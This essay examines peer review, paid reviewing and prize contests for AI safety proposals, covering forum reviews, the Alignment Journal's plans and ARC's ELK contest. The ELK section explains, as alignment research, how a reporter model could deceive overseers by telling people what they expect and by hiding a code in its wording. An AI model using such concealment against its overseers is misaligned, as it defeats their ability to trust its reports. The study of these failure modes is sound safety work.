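Three reviewers, at least one of them from outside the author's field, seems a reasonable default for a safety proposal. Six reviewers from two or three fields would be better for a plan a company intends to rely on. At the usual four hours each, that would take about 24 hours of reading, which is very little compared with the harm a bad deployment could do. But six good reviews don't show that a plan is safe. If a proposal has ten flaws and each has an independent 88% chance of being found, the chance of finding all ten is just under 30%, and a missed flaw may be the one that matters.

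### When nobody knows what the flaws are

The 30% figure comes from medicine and may not apply to AI safety proposals. The people who planted the errors knew how many there were and had chosen ones that other specialists would recognise. Nobody can count the flaws in a plan for controlling an AI system that doesn't exist yet, and specialists may disagree about whether a particular objection is a flaw. The NeurIPS experiments don't show what share of flaws reviewers find, because they compared committees' verdicts, and two committees can agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the length of their reference lists.

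Reviewers may find flaws at a lower rate in conceptual proposals. Arthur, in *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, examined what 45 reviewers wrote about 12 articles. The reviewers caught errors in how researchers had done a study, but were much less aware of errors in the assumptions behind it. Arthur's study was small and preliminary, but its finding is relevant because a safety proposal may consist almost entirely of assumptions, such as that three monitors will fail independently.

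Researchers could measure the rate more directly with old proposals whose flaws came to light later. They would give each proposal to reviewers who hadn't seen it or the later criticism, and count how many found the known flaw. If 9 out of 30 found it, the true rate for that flaw would be between about 15% and 49%. This method would probably slightly overstate how often reviewers find flaws, because it could only use flaws that somebody eventually noticed. A later section covers similar tests on AI reviewers.

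An organiser can roughly estimate how many flaws remain in a new proposal from the overlap between reviewers' lists. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. If one reviewer finds *a* real flaws, another finds *b*, and *c* are on both lists, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*. Suppose two alignment researchers review the three-monitor plan separately, and one finds six flaws and the other finds five, with two in common. The estimated total is 15 flaws, of which they have found nine, so about six remain.

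With lists this short, the estimate could easily be far off. It also leaves out any flaws that neither reviewer could have seen. If a third of the flaws are invisible to alignment researchers, comparing two of their lists will on average underestimate the total by about a third. In the example where each field has its own blind spot, comparing a researcher's list with an engineer's would overestimate it by about a third, because fewer flaws are visible to both. An organiser could make both comparisons. The most worrying result would be serious flaws on the engineer's list that none of the alignment researchers mentioned.

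## Running a formal review

To compare a researcher's list of flaws with an engineer's, an organiser has to find both people, agree terms with them, collect their reports, let the author respond and publish some kind of verdict. This seems routine because journals have done it for so long, but people in AI safety have tried it only a few times, and their attempts have run into trouble at different steps.

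### Two reviews on the Alignment Forum

In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* (2021), Shimi, Collman and Perret set out to learn what peer review for AI alignment would look like by reviewing posts themselves. They asked forum users to suggest posts, and several suggested their own. One user asked whether the team would get each author's permission first. The team thought that anyone who publishes on an open forum would value a thoughtful review, but agreed that they should at least notify authors. The user still preferred asking permission, because some accomplished people were already reluctant to post for fear of harming their reputations.

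Shimi wrote the first review, *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), on behalf of all three. It covers Daniel Kokotajlo's post about how soon AI might transform the world. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) Ajeya Cotra had estimated in an earlier report that there was about a 50% chance that 2020 methods would be enough to build transformative AI with up to a trillion times more computing power. Kokotajlo described systems that people could build with that much computing power. He argued that anyone who expected those systems to be transformative should raise the 50% estimate and, other things being equal, expect transformative AI sooner.

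The reviewers summarised Kokotajlo's post, judged it on its own terms, asked how much it mattered to the field and suggested follow-up work. They found the scenarios worrying but complained that he had left important details in his references. They mainly objected that he never showed how anyone could get a trillion times more computing power soon. They admitted that none of them had studied Cotra's report in full.

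Kokotajlo thanked the reviewers and replied that he didn't expect anyone to get that much computing power soon either. He was using the trillion-fold figure as a ceiling. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% chance that a trillion-fold increase or less would be enough, including a 20% chance that a million-fold increase would be. If the scenarios persuade the reader to raise the 50% to 80%, and all the possibilities below the ceiling grow in proportion, the million-fold case rises from 20% to 32%. One reviewer conceded that, in a key sentence, he had misread "by" a certain amount of computing power as "at" that amount.

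The discussion under the review then produced a better objection, that ruling out one possibility needn't make the others more likely in proportion. One participant gave an example with two coins. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if only the second does, and 3 if neither does, so the chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. Learning that the second coin landed heads rules out a score of 3. Scaling up the other two in proportion would put the chance of scoring 1 at two thirds, but it is still one half, because you have learned nothing about the first coin. Similarly, a reader could become sure that a trillion-fold increase is enough without learning anything about a million-fold one. Kokotajlo accepted the general point but thought most readers should still update roughly as he had described.

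If the reviewers had sent Kokotajlo a draft, they could have dropped the objection based on a misreading and published the better one. The misreading also spread. The organiser of a later prize round praised the review, and Kokotajlo complained that the review had misrepresented him. The organiser agreed that its claim about Kokotajlo's premise was unfair, and said he would ideally have read more of the exchange first. Kokotajlo still supported giving the reviewers a prize.

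Jérémy Perret wrote the second review, which covered Abram Demski's research agenda on "learning normativity". Demski wanted machines to learn norms from unreliable human feedback, as people learn a language even though nobody can state all its rules. Perret objected that language has no single correct usage for a machine to approach, since journalism and fiction, for example, have conflicting norms. He also thought that the technical last section belonged in a separate post, and that Demski hadn't shown why his requirements mattered for safety (a later post did argue this). These comments are useful, but they are mostly about how Demski presented the agenda, and a reader couldn't have judged from them whether it could work.

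The series has only these two reviews. The team had hoped to learn enough to write guidelines for an official review process, but apparently never wrote them. They don't seem to have announced why they stopped, though it may have been because reading each post closely was too much work for three volunteers.

### The LessWrong Review

LessWrong's annual review spreads the work over many more people and waits at least a year before starting. Users nominate posts by voting, write reviews, and then hold a final vote. *The 2021 Review Phase* describes the round for posts from 2021, which ran into early 2023. By the end of nominations, 139 people had cast 1,815 votes and written 72 reviews. A post needed only one review to reach the final vote.

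Voting is evidently much more popular than reviewing. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) lists 291 nominated posts for that round and 339 for the next. With 72 reviews for 291 posts, at least three quarters had no review when the review phase began.

After a year, readers can see whether anyone used an idea and whether later work contradicted it. This helps them judge the idea's importance, but it is too late to correct details, because the author may have moved on to other work and other people may have built on the mistake. One of the organisers suggested in a forum discussion that detailed reviews are probably more useful soon after publication, and broad ones a couple of years later. Both kinds could easily coexist, but the annual review provides only the broad kind.

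The organisers also offered prizes for good reviews. According to *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, they had awarded $4,425 by then, usually $50 to $100 per prize, with a maximum of $200. A $50 prize for a review that took four hours works out to $12.50 an hour. In *Prizes for the 2021 Review*, which covers awards for posts, the organiser wrote that he would have liked much larger prizes, but money was scarcer after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to such causes. He also wondered how much a prize meant to authors whose employers already paid them to write.

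In an early prize round for posts from 2022, six of the ten winners had reviewed their own posts. Authors are often the first to know what has gone wrong with their work since publication, so it makes sense to reward them for admitting it. But an author reviewing their own post is likely to miss the same problems they missed when writing it.

### Do forum readers check the details?

LessWrong's organisers encouraged alignment researchers to use the site's annual review to test peer review in their field. Rohin Shah, who had edited the Alignment Newsletter, doubted it would work. He agreed that a lot of alignment writing was confused or poorly argued, but he expected reviewers to repeat familiar disagreements about whether the work was worth doing. In his view, forum commenters weren't very good at engaging with details and typically didn't know enough machine learning to judge a technical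 paper. He thought reviewers would have to reason better than the authors. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research said he felt the same way.

Someone replied that reviewers can be useful even if they make as many mistakes as authors, as long as they make different ones. This is clearly right, and it's also why an engineer is useful on a panel of alignment researchers. Shah accepted the argument but still didn't expect forum reviewers to catch much.

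The reviews of Kokotajlo's post give some support to each side. The Shimi team put in unusual effort and still misunderstood a premise. But nostalgebraist, the blogger who invented the logit lens, reviewed the post for the annual review and asked about a detail, namely what abilities one would get from running 50,000 training steps instead of 1,600. Forums can attract people who ask such questions, although nobody can count on one turning up for a particular post.

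Shah also pointed out that he reviewed other people's papers in private. Making a review public would take him perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and meet a higher standard. If he is even roughly right, there is a good deal of detailed criticism that only one author ever sees. An organiser could make some of it public with little extra work by asking for a private review first and a short public summary afterwards.

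In the same discussion, a researcher described a journal that would pay for careful reviews, reject unsuitable papers within a week and return first reviews within two weeks. Another objected that a new venue would divide readers' attention. A third said that they had heard several such ideas before and that none had been carried out, mostly because everyone was busy.

### One report, many reviewers

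A funder can get around the shortage by commissioning reviews of a single important work. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, drafted a long report on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review it in writing, and Carlsmith published the reviews with short replies.

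Carlsmith had divided the argument into six premises and given each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use | 40% |
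| Some misaligned systems will seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Reviewers could dispute a particular premise and give their own probability for it, which is much more informative than a verdict on the whole report.

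Their totals ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of MIRI. Kokotajlo, another reviewer, gave 65%. Some of this range comes from multiplying the probabilities. A reader who gives every premise 90% gets a total of 53%, while one who gives every premise 50% gets 1.6%. Some people also object to the step-by-step layout, because readers tend to choose a cautious middling number at each step and forget that the earlier steps, if true, make the later ones more likely. Long chains would then give totals that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

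No editor could sensibly have turned these reviews into an acceptance or a rejection. An average of the totals would also have been of very little use to readers, since it would depend almost entirely on the few highest ones. Publishing the reviews in full, with the premises numbered, was the right choice, because readers can see which premise two reviewers disagree about and investigate it. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%. The reviews may have contributed, but he had other reasons to change his mind over that year.

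### Paid reviews at ODYSSEY

The people behind the Alignment Journal tried a cheaper system than commissioning a whole panel for every paper. They used it for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in the ILIAD series on the mathematics of alignment, and offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and another $200 if it was excellent. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn a further $100 by writing a reviewer abstract, a short public summary of the paper's content, strengths and weaknesses.

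They put the average at $300 per review and 2.5 reviews per paper, which comes to $750 per paper, or $850 with the abstract. If every review was at least useful, an average of $300 means half earned the higher rate. Even the lower rate was slightly above the $179 in salary that an ordinary scientific review costs, according to the survey in *Scientific sinkhole*. When the organisers described the scheme, they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the payments.

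The paid reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to respond to authors after the conference. The organisers suggested tying pay to the whole exchange, but noted that the conference deadline might explain the prompt first reports. There was no comparison group of unpaid reviewers facing the same deadline, so the effect of the pay is unknown.

The reviewer abstracts are easier to assess, because the organisers published three of them next to the authors' own. One is for Aryeh Brill's paper on why larger AI models perform better. In his own abstract, Brill reports that general capabilities "emerge abruptly" once a model passes a certain size. Someone who read only his version might conclude that the next model could suddenly become much more capable halfway through training.

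Rif Saurous's reviewer abstract prevents this misunderstanding by explaining that the paper describes an idealised model with a fixed capacity to divide between circuits for single tasks and general circuits, which use more capacity but help with every task. Below a certain capacity, the best division puts everything into single-task circuits, and above it a large share suddenly goes to general ones. The paper doesn't model learning, so the jump comes from comparing models of different sizes and can't show what happens while one of them trains. Saurous also notes that the paper doesn't explain why so many general circuits appear at once, and that nobody knows which parameter values are realistic.

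Saurous's few paragraphs help a lot, but they don't replace the author's abstract. Brill also reports that general capabilities become relatively less important after the jump, which Saurous leaves out.

Reviewers can also point out a weakness that the author has criticised in others' work. In another of the three papers, Abram Demski studies whether an agent using updateless decision theory, which means following the plan that looked best before it observed anything, would want to keep that theory or rewrite itself. In his abstract, he describes earlier proofs as unsatisfying because they rely on strong assumptions. Daniel Herrmann warns in the reviewer abstract that Demski's theorems also rely on strong assumptions, including the assumption that copies of an agent can recognise each other and coordinate. Herrmann also thinks the paper's most important contribution may be its definition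 of a fair decision problem, which Demski does not mention in his abstract.

The instructions asked for 150 to 500 words and told reviewers to avoid an overall assessment. Reviewers were to describe a deficiency explicitly instead of calling something weak, so that readers could judge for themselves. The instructions could also have asked reviewers to state what they had checked. Neither Saurous nor Herrmann states whether anyone worked through the mathematics line by line, which a company would need to know before relying on a theorem.

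### The Alignment Journal's board and standards

The Alignment Journal has eight senior editors, who make its scholarly decisions. One of them oversees each paper and usually recruits an action editor to run the review. The full board handles appeals and disputes, and for now it decides policy by consensus. The journal also has seven advisers, including Paul Christiano, who helped originate reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. The advisers don't normally handle papers, but one may serve as an ombudsman for complaints against the editors.

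To be accepted, a paper must meet three main criteria. It must be correct and state its caveats as prominently as they deserve, in the abstract if necessary. It must improve our understanding of intelligent systems, which a better test score usually doesn't do. And it must be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. A paper doesn't strictly have to be new, so a good synthesis of other people's results could qualify.

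The editors also want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The three-monitor plan would not qualify, but a theorem about when monitors built from the same model fail together would. The journal is currently unlikely to review work on governance or security practice, which excludes most company safety plans. Flaws in those plans are the most likely to hurt somebody soon.

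Philosophical work is harder to review. A commenter on *An Alignment Journal* argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical, and asked whether the journal would accept very speculative work, while admitting that it would be especially hard to review. The journal's published scope includes moral philosophy, as well as conceptual arguments that are "precise enough to be wrong". That seems a sensible requirement, since a reviewer can't do much with an argument that no objection could affect.

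The editors want more negative results, including impossibility proofs and attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a reason the author can explain. Researchers rarely write up such failures, so others may spend months repeating them. But a journal that invites refutations will receive some of its own editors' work. Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, for example, are on the senior board and each lead a research programme that a submission might attack. The founders had not yet decided on a conflict-of-interest policy when they published their draft plans. At a minimum, editors should have no part in decisions about papers that criticise or support their own work.

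As of the first week of October 2026, the journal didn't seem to have announced its planned opening to all authors or a first published paper, so what follows about its reviews describes a plan.

### Finding reviewers

The founders of the Alignment Journal chose a journal over a conference partly because they wanted reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, who might be missing from a conference's pool of submitting authors. Authors may suggest reviewers, but editors will normally invite at most one of those suggested. The journal also plans to announce each paper that passes the initial desk review and let any researcher volunteer to review it, as the physics journal *SciPost Physics* does. Editors would judge volunteers by their expertise, as they would any other reviewer.

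People who volunteer to review a paper because it interests them will probably read it more carefully than people an editor had to persuade. Some volunteers will be the author's friends or rivals. The founders still expect less bias from volunteers than from reviewers the author suggests, and they are probably right, because a rival at least has a reason to look for flaws. The system will be less good at attracting outsiders. A reliability engineer who has never heard of the journal won't volunteer to review its paper on monitors, so an editor still has to find one and ask for a review.

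If a paper is announced on the list but the journal never publishes it, people can work out that the editors rejected it or the author withdrew it. This may deter some authors, especially those from fields where rejections are private. Feedback on the plan to announce papers was mixed but more positive than negative.

Authors also can't publish the same work in another journal or conference, because the journal is archival. The founders recognise that this makes a new and unproven journal a riskier choice for authors. A review without this condition would attract more papers, but reviewers might spend hours improving work that another journal gets the credit for.

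### What the pay formula rewards

The founders expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. They suggested one possible formula as a starting point, in which a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 per page, not counting appendices, and double that sum for an excellent review. The reviewer would then get $100 for each week the review was early, against a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract.

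The basic sum for a 20-page paper is $100 + 20 × $20, or $500. A standard review that arrives a week early earns $600. An excellent one that arrives two weeks early earns 2 × $500 + $200, or $1,200, and the abstract brings the total to $1,500.

| Length of paper | Standard, on time | Standard, a week early | Excellent, on time | Excellent, two weeks early, with abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | $200 | $300 | $400 | $900 |
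| 20 pages | $500 | $600 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| 50 pages | $1,100 | $1,200 | $2,200 | $2,700 |

Quality affects the payment much more than speed does for a long paper, but for a five-page paper, delivering two weeks early adds as much as doing an excellent job. This could be a problem for counterexamples, which are often short but can take a long time to check. A higher minimum payment would fix this.

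Reviewers also earn nothing under the formula for reading appendices, even though an appendix can reveal the most important flaw, as it did in the three-monitor plan. The founders want to stop authors from padding papers, and they mention possible guidelines on a paper's "effective" length. They could let the editor name any appendix that a reviewer must read and count its pages toward the reviewer's pay.

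Another problem is that the speed bonus rewards the first report, and first reports were already prompt at ODYSSEY. The founders hope the bonus will also encourage quick replies to authors, but a reviewer who has collected it has no further reason to hurry. The journal could hold back a third of the payment until the reviewer has answered the author's response.

The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable. Three standard reviews that each arrive a week early, plus one abstract, would cost $2,100. Three excellent reviews that arrive two weeks early would cost $3,900, which is still small compared with the cost of producing the paper.

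The founders acknowledge several risks. Reviewers may dispute the editor's judgement of their work, or come to feel that favourable reviews earn more. Editors may be generous to friends. Other academics may see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Editors with a budget may favour short papers, though the founders think this can be appropriate because long papers take more effort to review. Some people can't accept payment, including most government researchers and foreign graduate students in the US on education visas. They could send the money to a nonprofit, but the founders admit this is a much weaker incentive. If the payments have bad effects, the founders intend to change or abandon them.

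They plan to judge the scheme by how quickly reviews arrive, whether editors agree about their quality and how satisfied the authors are. These criteria don't measure whether paid reviewers find more flaws, and authors may well be most satisfied when reviewers find none. A planted-error trial would be a better test. If the number of errors found varies as much among alignment reviewers as it did among the *BMJ*'s, with a standard deviation of about 1.9, a trial would need about 57 paid and 57 unpaid reviewers to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of one error found per reviewer. At $600 each, the paid group would cost about $34,000, the same as reviewing eleven papers at the expected rate.

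### Letting authors answer

The journal's reviewers will be able to ask the author questions before they write a full report. The founders hope this will seldom be necessary, since needing to ask suggests that the paper is unclear. But one question to Kokotajlo would have removed the main objection from the first Alignment Forum review, so reviewers should probably ask whenever their case depends on an unstated assumption.

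Reviewers will be anonymous during the review, and the discussion will be confidential. If the journal accepts the paper, it will publish the reviewers' names unless there is a reason not to. The founders expect confidentiality to make people more honest and protect junior reviewers from retaliation, but it also lets lazy reviewers avoid embarrassment and stops readers from examining disputes for themselves.

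Publishing reviewers' names after a paper is accepted gives them credit, but a reviewer who unfairly gets a good paper rejected stays anonymous, a problem the founders acknowledge. It may also put a reviewer's name next to an accepted paper they raised serious objections to. Reviewers who fear retaliation need an easy way to keep their names off, and they should get it before they agree to review.

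Authors don't have to endorse the reviewer abstract, but they can ask for changes. If they can't persuade the reviewers or editors, they can withdraw the paper, in which case nothing is published. The founders worried that this would cause fights at ODYSSEY, but there were very few. That is encouraging, though some reviewers may have softened their criticism because they knew the author would read it first. Editors should be prepared to lose a paper occasionally, and an author's refusal to publish next to an accurate caveat gives them useful information about the paper.

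### Publishing a verdict

The journal plans to set a fairly modest bar for acceptance and give a small number of awards to outstanding papers. Reviewers then don't have to agree on one exact threshold, which the NeurIPS committees could not do reliably. But prestige would come mostly from awards chosen by editors, and the founders concede that this process is less transparent and harder to appeal.

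Only accepted papers get a reviewer abstract. A rejected safety proposal remains on arXiv, where a company can adopt it without learning why the reviewers rejected it. Under the draft plans, reviewers may adapt their own comments, but not the author's, and post them publicly. If that applies to rejected papers, editors should encourage reviewers to do so whenever a paper was rejected for a serious flaw.

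The Unjournal, a nonprofit that works mainly in economics and social science, pays experts to evaluate research that is already public, then posts their reports and ratings. It doesn't accept, reject or publish the research, so authors can still send it to a journal. Its evaluators have covered a survey of experts on good safety practices for AI companies and a long-run forecasting tournament on existential risks. The Alignment Journal would probably turn away work in both areas.

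Public evaluation is useful only if it arrives in time. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord published an influential argument that reinforcement learning was becoming a very inefficient way to improve AI models. His numbers depended on slopes he read from company charts with parts of the axes removed. The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) describes this as the kind of argument The Unjournal is well placed to audit. Six months after Ord published the argument, nobody had independently checked his chain of calculations. By then other researchers had published new training methods and different scaling results, and the organisers were asking whether an evaluation was still worthwhile.

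A narrow audit may have been a better goal than a full evaluation. One person could have remeasured the slopes in a couple of days and published only that, leaving the wider question for later. The Unjournal was considering such an audit, along with a broader review of the evidence. It was also asking for advice on its whole approach to AI, because it had treated the area as a priority for more than a year without settling on a strategy. It had received eight responses but had not set a date for a call.

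## Prize contests and critique events

A prize contest has a deadline, so it can't drift for six months as the evaluation of Ord's argument did, and it may attract people an editor wouldn't have thought to ask. AI safety organisations have run several, some paying for proposals and others for critiques. The best documented one paid strangers to work on a problem the organisers couldn't solve.

### A diamond behind a camera

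The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* gives the rules of that contest, which ran in January and February 2022. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report honestly what it already knows. The Center (ARC) was then a nonprofit about a year old with two researchers, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu.

In ARC's example, an AI system operates the defences of a vault that holds a diamond. A person watches the vault through a camera but can't follow most of what the system does. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any series of actions. The person approves a series if the diamond is still there at the end of the forecast.

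But some action sequences end with a thief taking the diamond and leaving a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The predictor forecasts that picture correctly, so in some sense its internal state contains the information that there will be a screen. ARC wants to train a second part, the reporter, to read that internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

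People can train the reporter on cases where they know the right answer, but two very different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. The direct translator reports the predictor's information about what happened. The human simulator reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when a theft fools the person, and then nobody can supply the right answer for training. An entrant therefore had to find a training method that produces the direct translator even if the human simulator is simpler and takes less compute to run.

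### Builders and breakers

ARC works on such problems using the builder-breaker method. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it would produce the wrong reporter. The builder then repairs or replaces the training method, and the process repeats. ARC's researchers normally play both roles. Because the breaker only has to show that such a world is possible, they can reject many ideas without implementing them.

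The contest invited everybody else to take the builder's role. ARC listed nine features of an unfavourable world. For example, translating the predictor's knowledge may take far more computation than simulating a person, and there may be no action that would reveal a theft after it happens. Entrants had to propose a method that would work in a world with all nine, or explain why some of them were impossible or couldn't occur together.

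Any proposal that ARC could defeat only with a new counterexample would earn at least $5,000. A proposal could earn $50,000 if ARC hadn't considered it and it either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. Entrants could also win a prize for a new counterexample, and they could email a rough outline first to ask whether it was likely to qualify.

For example, the human simulator gives the same answer whether the camera shows a real diamond or a picture of one, while the translator gives different answers. A builder might therefore propose rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. But a dishonest reporter can also vary its answers, by using that state as a random seed to choose among the many stories a person would find believable. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals of this kind received only honourable mentions.

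The builder next proposes rewarding the reporter according to how much its answers help a second AI system work out something, such as the predictor's internal state. Random stories shouldn't help much. The breaker replies that the reporter can hide a code in its wording. Choosing between "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond's safe" conveys one bit of information, and twenty such choices can distinguish about a million messages, so the reporter can help the second system without telling the person the truth.

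Builders responded by allowing only short answers, such as yes or no, and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. The breaker can then put the code into answers that the others don't constrain, such as those about what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A builder can stop asking about the moon, but ARC thought tampering always leaves some facts that can't be determined from the camera's pictures, including whether any tampering has happened. This counterexample needed a further pessimistic assumption about the world, so proposals that survived until this point won prizes.

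Another prizewinning strategy was to train a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. Some invented numbers show why it is attractive. Suppose that training produces whichever reporter is simpler, and that the human simulator has a complexity of 1,000 while the translator for the final, very capable predictor has a complexity of 5,000. Training a reporter from scratch for that predictor would produce the simulator. But the translator for a very simple predictor might have a complexity of only 200, so training would produce the translator. If each improvement to the predictor then adds 100 to the translator's complexity, and switching to the simulator would add 1,000, updating the translator is always easier. After 48 improvements, the reporter has the 5,000 complexity needed for the final predictor and is still honest.

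The counterexample is a predictor that at some point acquires a new way of forecasting. Suppose translating the new part would add 2,000 at once. Simulating a person adds only 1,000, so training produces a reporter that is honest about the old part of the predictor but tells people what they would expect to hear about the new part. This objection applies beyond the contest, because ARC thinks many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because each later update is small.

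### What ARC got for $274,000

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*, and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The awards totalled $274,000, or about $1,390 per proposal, compared with the roughly $850 that ODYSSEY's organisers expected to pay for each paper review. ARC's figure covers only the money given to entrants and excludes the cost of staff time spent reading the proposals.

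The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and the proposals converged more than it had expected. ARC names 16 people or teams whose proposals used the strategy of making the reporter useful to another AI system. One of them, Holden Karnofsky, sat on ARC's board and couldn't take a prize. If each of the others received at least the minimum prize, ARC paid at least $75,000 for variations on that strategy.

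The entrants may have converged because there are few plausible strategies, in which case ARC's researchers had already found most of them. Or they may have converged because they had all read the same long report, with the same example strategies and counterexamples. The contest results aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. An organiser could test them by giving half the entrants the full report and the other half only the problem, then checking which half produced more ideas new to the organiser.

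ARC might not regard the duplicates as waste, because it ran the contest partly to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and it was looking for people to hire. One participant who later reviewed the ELK report guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with it, and quite plausibly more than 500. The participant got most of the value from seeing the builder-breaker method used and having to think through why a training strategy might produce a dishonest system. One of the participant's friends came to Berkeley to work on ELK, stayed in the field and became a research resident at Anthropic.

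The same participant found the report long and dense, and met many people who couldn't tell what solving ELK would leave unsolved. So much discussion of one problem might also have made people's thinking less independent. These are one person's impressions, and people who gave up on the report early are unlikely to have written a review.

Another entrant had suggested training many reporters and picking out the unusual ones, expecting honest reporters to be rare. In the discussion of the results, somebody explained that there are exponentially many variants of the human simulator, so an unusual reporter is much more likely to be another simulator than a translator. The entrant agreed that the idea was a dead end. This short comment brought the proposal to level 4 on the scale of success, where the author answers or changes the proposal.

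ARC did less to correct its own mistakes. It said that its standards had differed somewhat between the two halves of the contest. It also said it had no doubt made plenty of errors and didn't have time to correct them. It warned that failing to win a prize wasn't a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

The participant disagreed with ARC mainly about judging proposals by the worst case. ARC rejected a proposal if it had a single counterexample, but the participant would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduced the chance of disaster. ARC's rule has a big advantage for research, because it lets researchers quickly reach a clear verdict on methods that nobody can test yet. It is less suitable for a company choosing among imperfect safeguards, because a method that fails in one scenario out of ten may still be the best available. ARC itself said that its bad cases might or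 might not arise in practice.

Nobody seems to have published a strategy that survives every counterexample. ARC moved on to a more mathematical approach. In late 2022 Christiano, Xu and Eric Neyman published *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, about making reasonable estimates from arguments that fall short of proof. ARC hoped to use such arguments to explain why the predictor normally expects to see the diamond, and to raise an alarm when that explanation no longer applied. The explanation shouldn't apply if the diamond appears only because of a screen in front of the camera.

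Other researchers have studied easier versions of ARC's problem in which they know the right answers. Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and could still recover much of the correct information from the models' internal activity. This is encouraging, but the researchers had put the mistakes there themselves and could check every answer, which people can't do in the cases ARC is concerned with.

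### A public list of plans and flaws

ARC asked for solutions to one problem, whereas AI-Plans, a website Kabir Kumar founded in 2023, collected criticism of every alignment plan it could find. Users add critiques to a plan and label each one a strength or a vulnerability. Other users vote on the critiques, and votes count for more when they come from people whose own contributions have done well. The plan's author can pick critiques to address and then post a new version.

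The reasoning was that writing a critique is easier than writing a plan, and voting on a critique is easier still, so a crowd could produce a lot of feedback with little effort. By January 2024 AI-Plans had more than 100 plans and more than 150 critiques, though another of its funding applications gives the number of plans as over 180. Both counts work out to only about one critique per plan. *Even briefer summary of ai-plans.com* had set a target of up to 1,000 plans, which would have left even fewer critics per plan.

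A member of LessWrong's team liked the idea but warned that the votes would be meaningful only if the site had voters with good judgement, and that many criticisms might well miss the point. The team member added that some plans make sense only after hours of conversation with their writers. Kumar replied that a serious plan should be clear, and that users can point out the flaw if it isn't. He was right that a lack of clarity is a flaw, but pointing it out doesn't help critics who have misunderstood the plan.

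A more basic problem is that the site's scoring lets a plan's strengths cancel out a serious flaw. A plan's score is the sum of the votes for its strengths minus the sum of the votes for its vulnerabilities. Suppose the three-monitor plan earns 20 points for its clear writing, cheap design and good test results, then loses 12 when someone points out that the monitors share a model. It still scores 8 and ranks above a sound but dull plan that scores 6, even though clear writing doesn't make the monitors independent.

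The subtraction can also exaggerate small problems. If three people describe the same minor flaw in different words and each description earns 5 points, the plan loses 15, more than it would lose for the fatal flaw. New plans start at the top of the list because nobody has criticised them yet. It would be better to show each plan's most serious unanswered flaw next to its name and to mark plans that no specialist has checked. ARC's rule is harsh, but it doesn't let a proposal make up for a counterexample with other merits.

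### The critique-a-thons

AI-Plans also held critique-a-thons. The first, in August 2023, drew more than 40 submissions and had a prize fund of $500, or at most about $12.50 per submission. The second, in September, drew more than 70. AI-Plans was always short of money. Kabir Kumar's account on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, lists donations of $500, $5,000 and $370 for AI-Plans, a total of about 2% of what ARC paid in prizes.

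Participants in the first event wrote 40 critiques over a few days, then refined their submissions into 11 finished critiques. Finding enough judges was harder than finding writers, and Kumar posted on LessWrong asking for help judging the finished critiques. He already had help from Peter Park, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, Aishwarya G, who facilitated courses at BlueDot Impact, and some independent researchers.

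The third event, in December 2023, had a better plan for judging. Participants first added short critiques to the site, with prizes of $100, $60 and $40 for those who added the most. They then worked in pairs, with one person arguing that a critique was true and the other that it was false. The next day they swapped sides before writing it up. Prizes for the written critiques were $400, $250 and $150.

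Swapping sides is a good idea, because a critic who has spent a day defending the plan is less likely to attack a claim its author never made. It also lets a beginner borrow the arguments of a more knowledgeable opponent. Paying for the number of critiques is a worse idea, since it rewards people for splitting one objection into five. (Critiques with a negative score didn't count, but a trivial point can easily avoid that.)

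*Review of Alignment Plan Critiques* gives the December results, with the judges' marks and many of their reasons. The judges were Park, Nate Soares of MIRI, the alignment researcher Ramana Kumar, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French organisation EffiSciences, and an anonymous researcher at a major AI company. They didn't see the critics' names. Park declined to mark a critique of a paper by his mentor and another that relied on a paper he had co-written.

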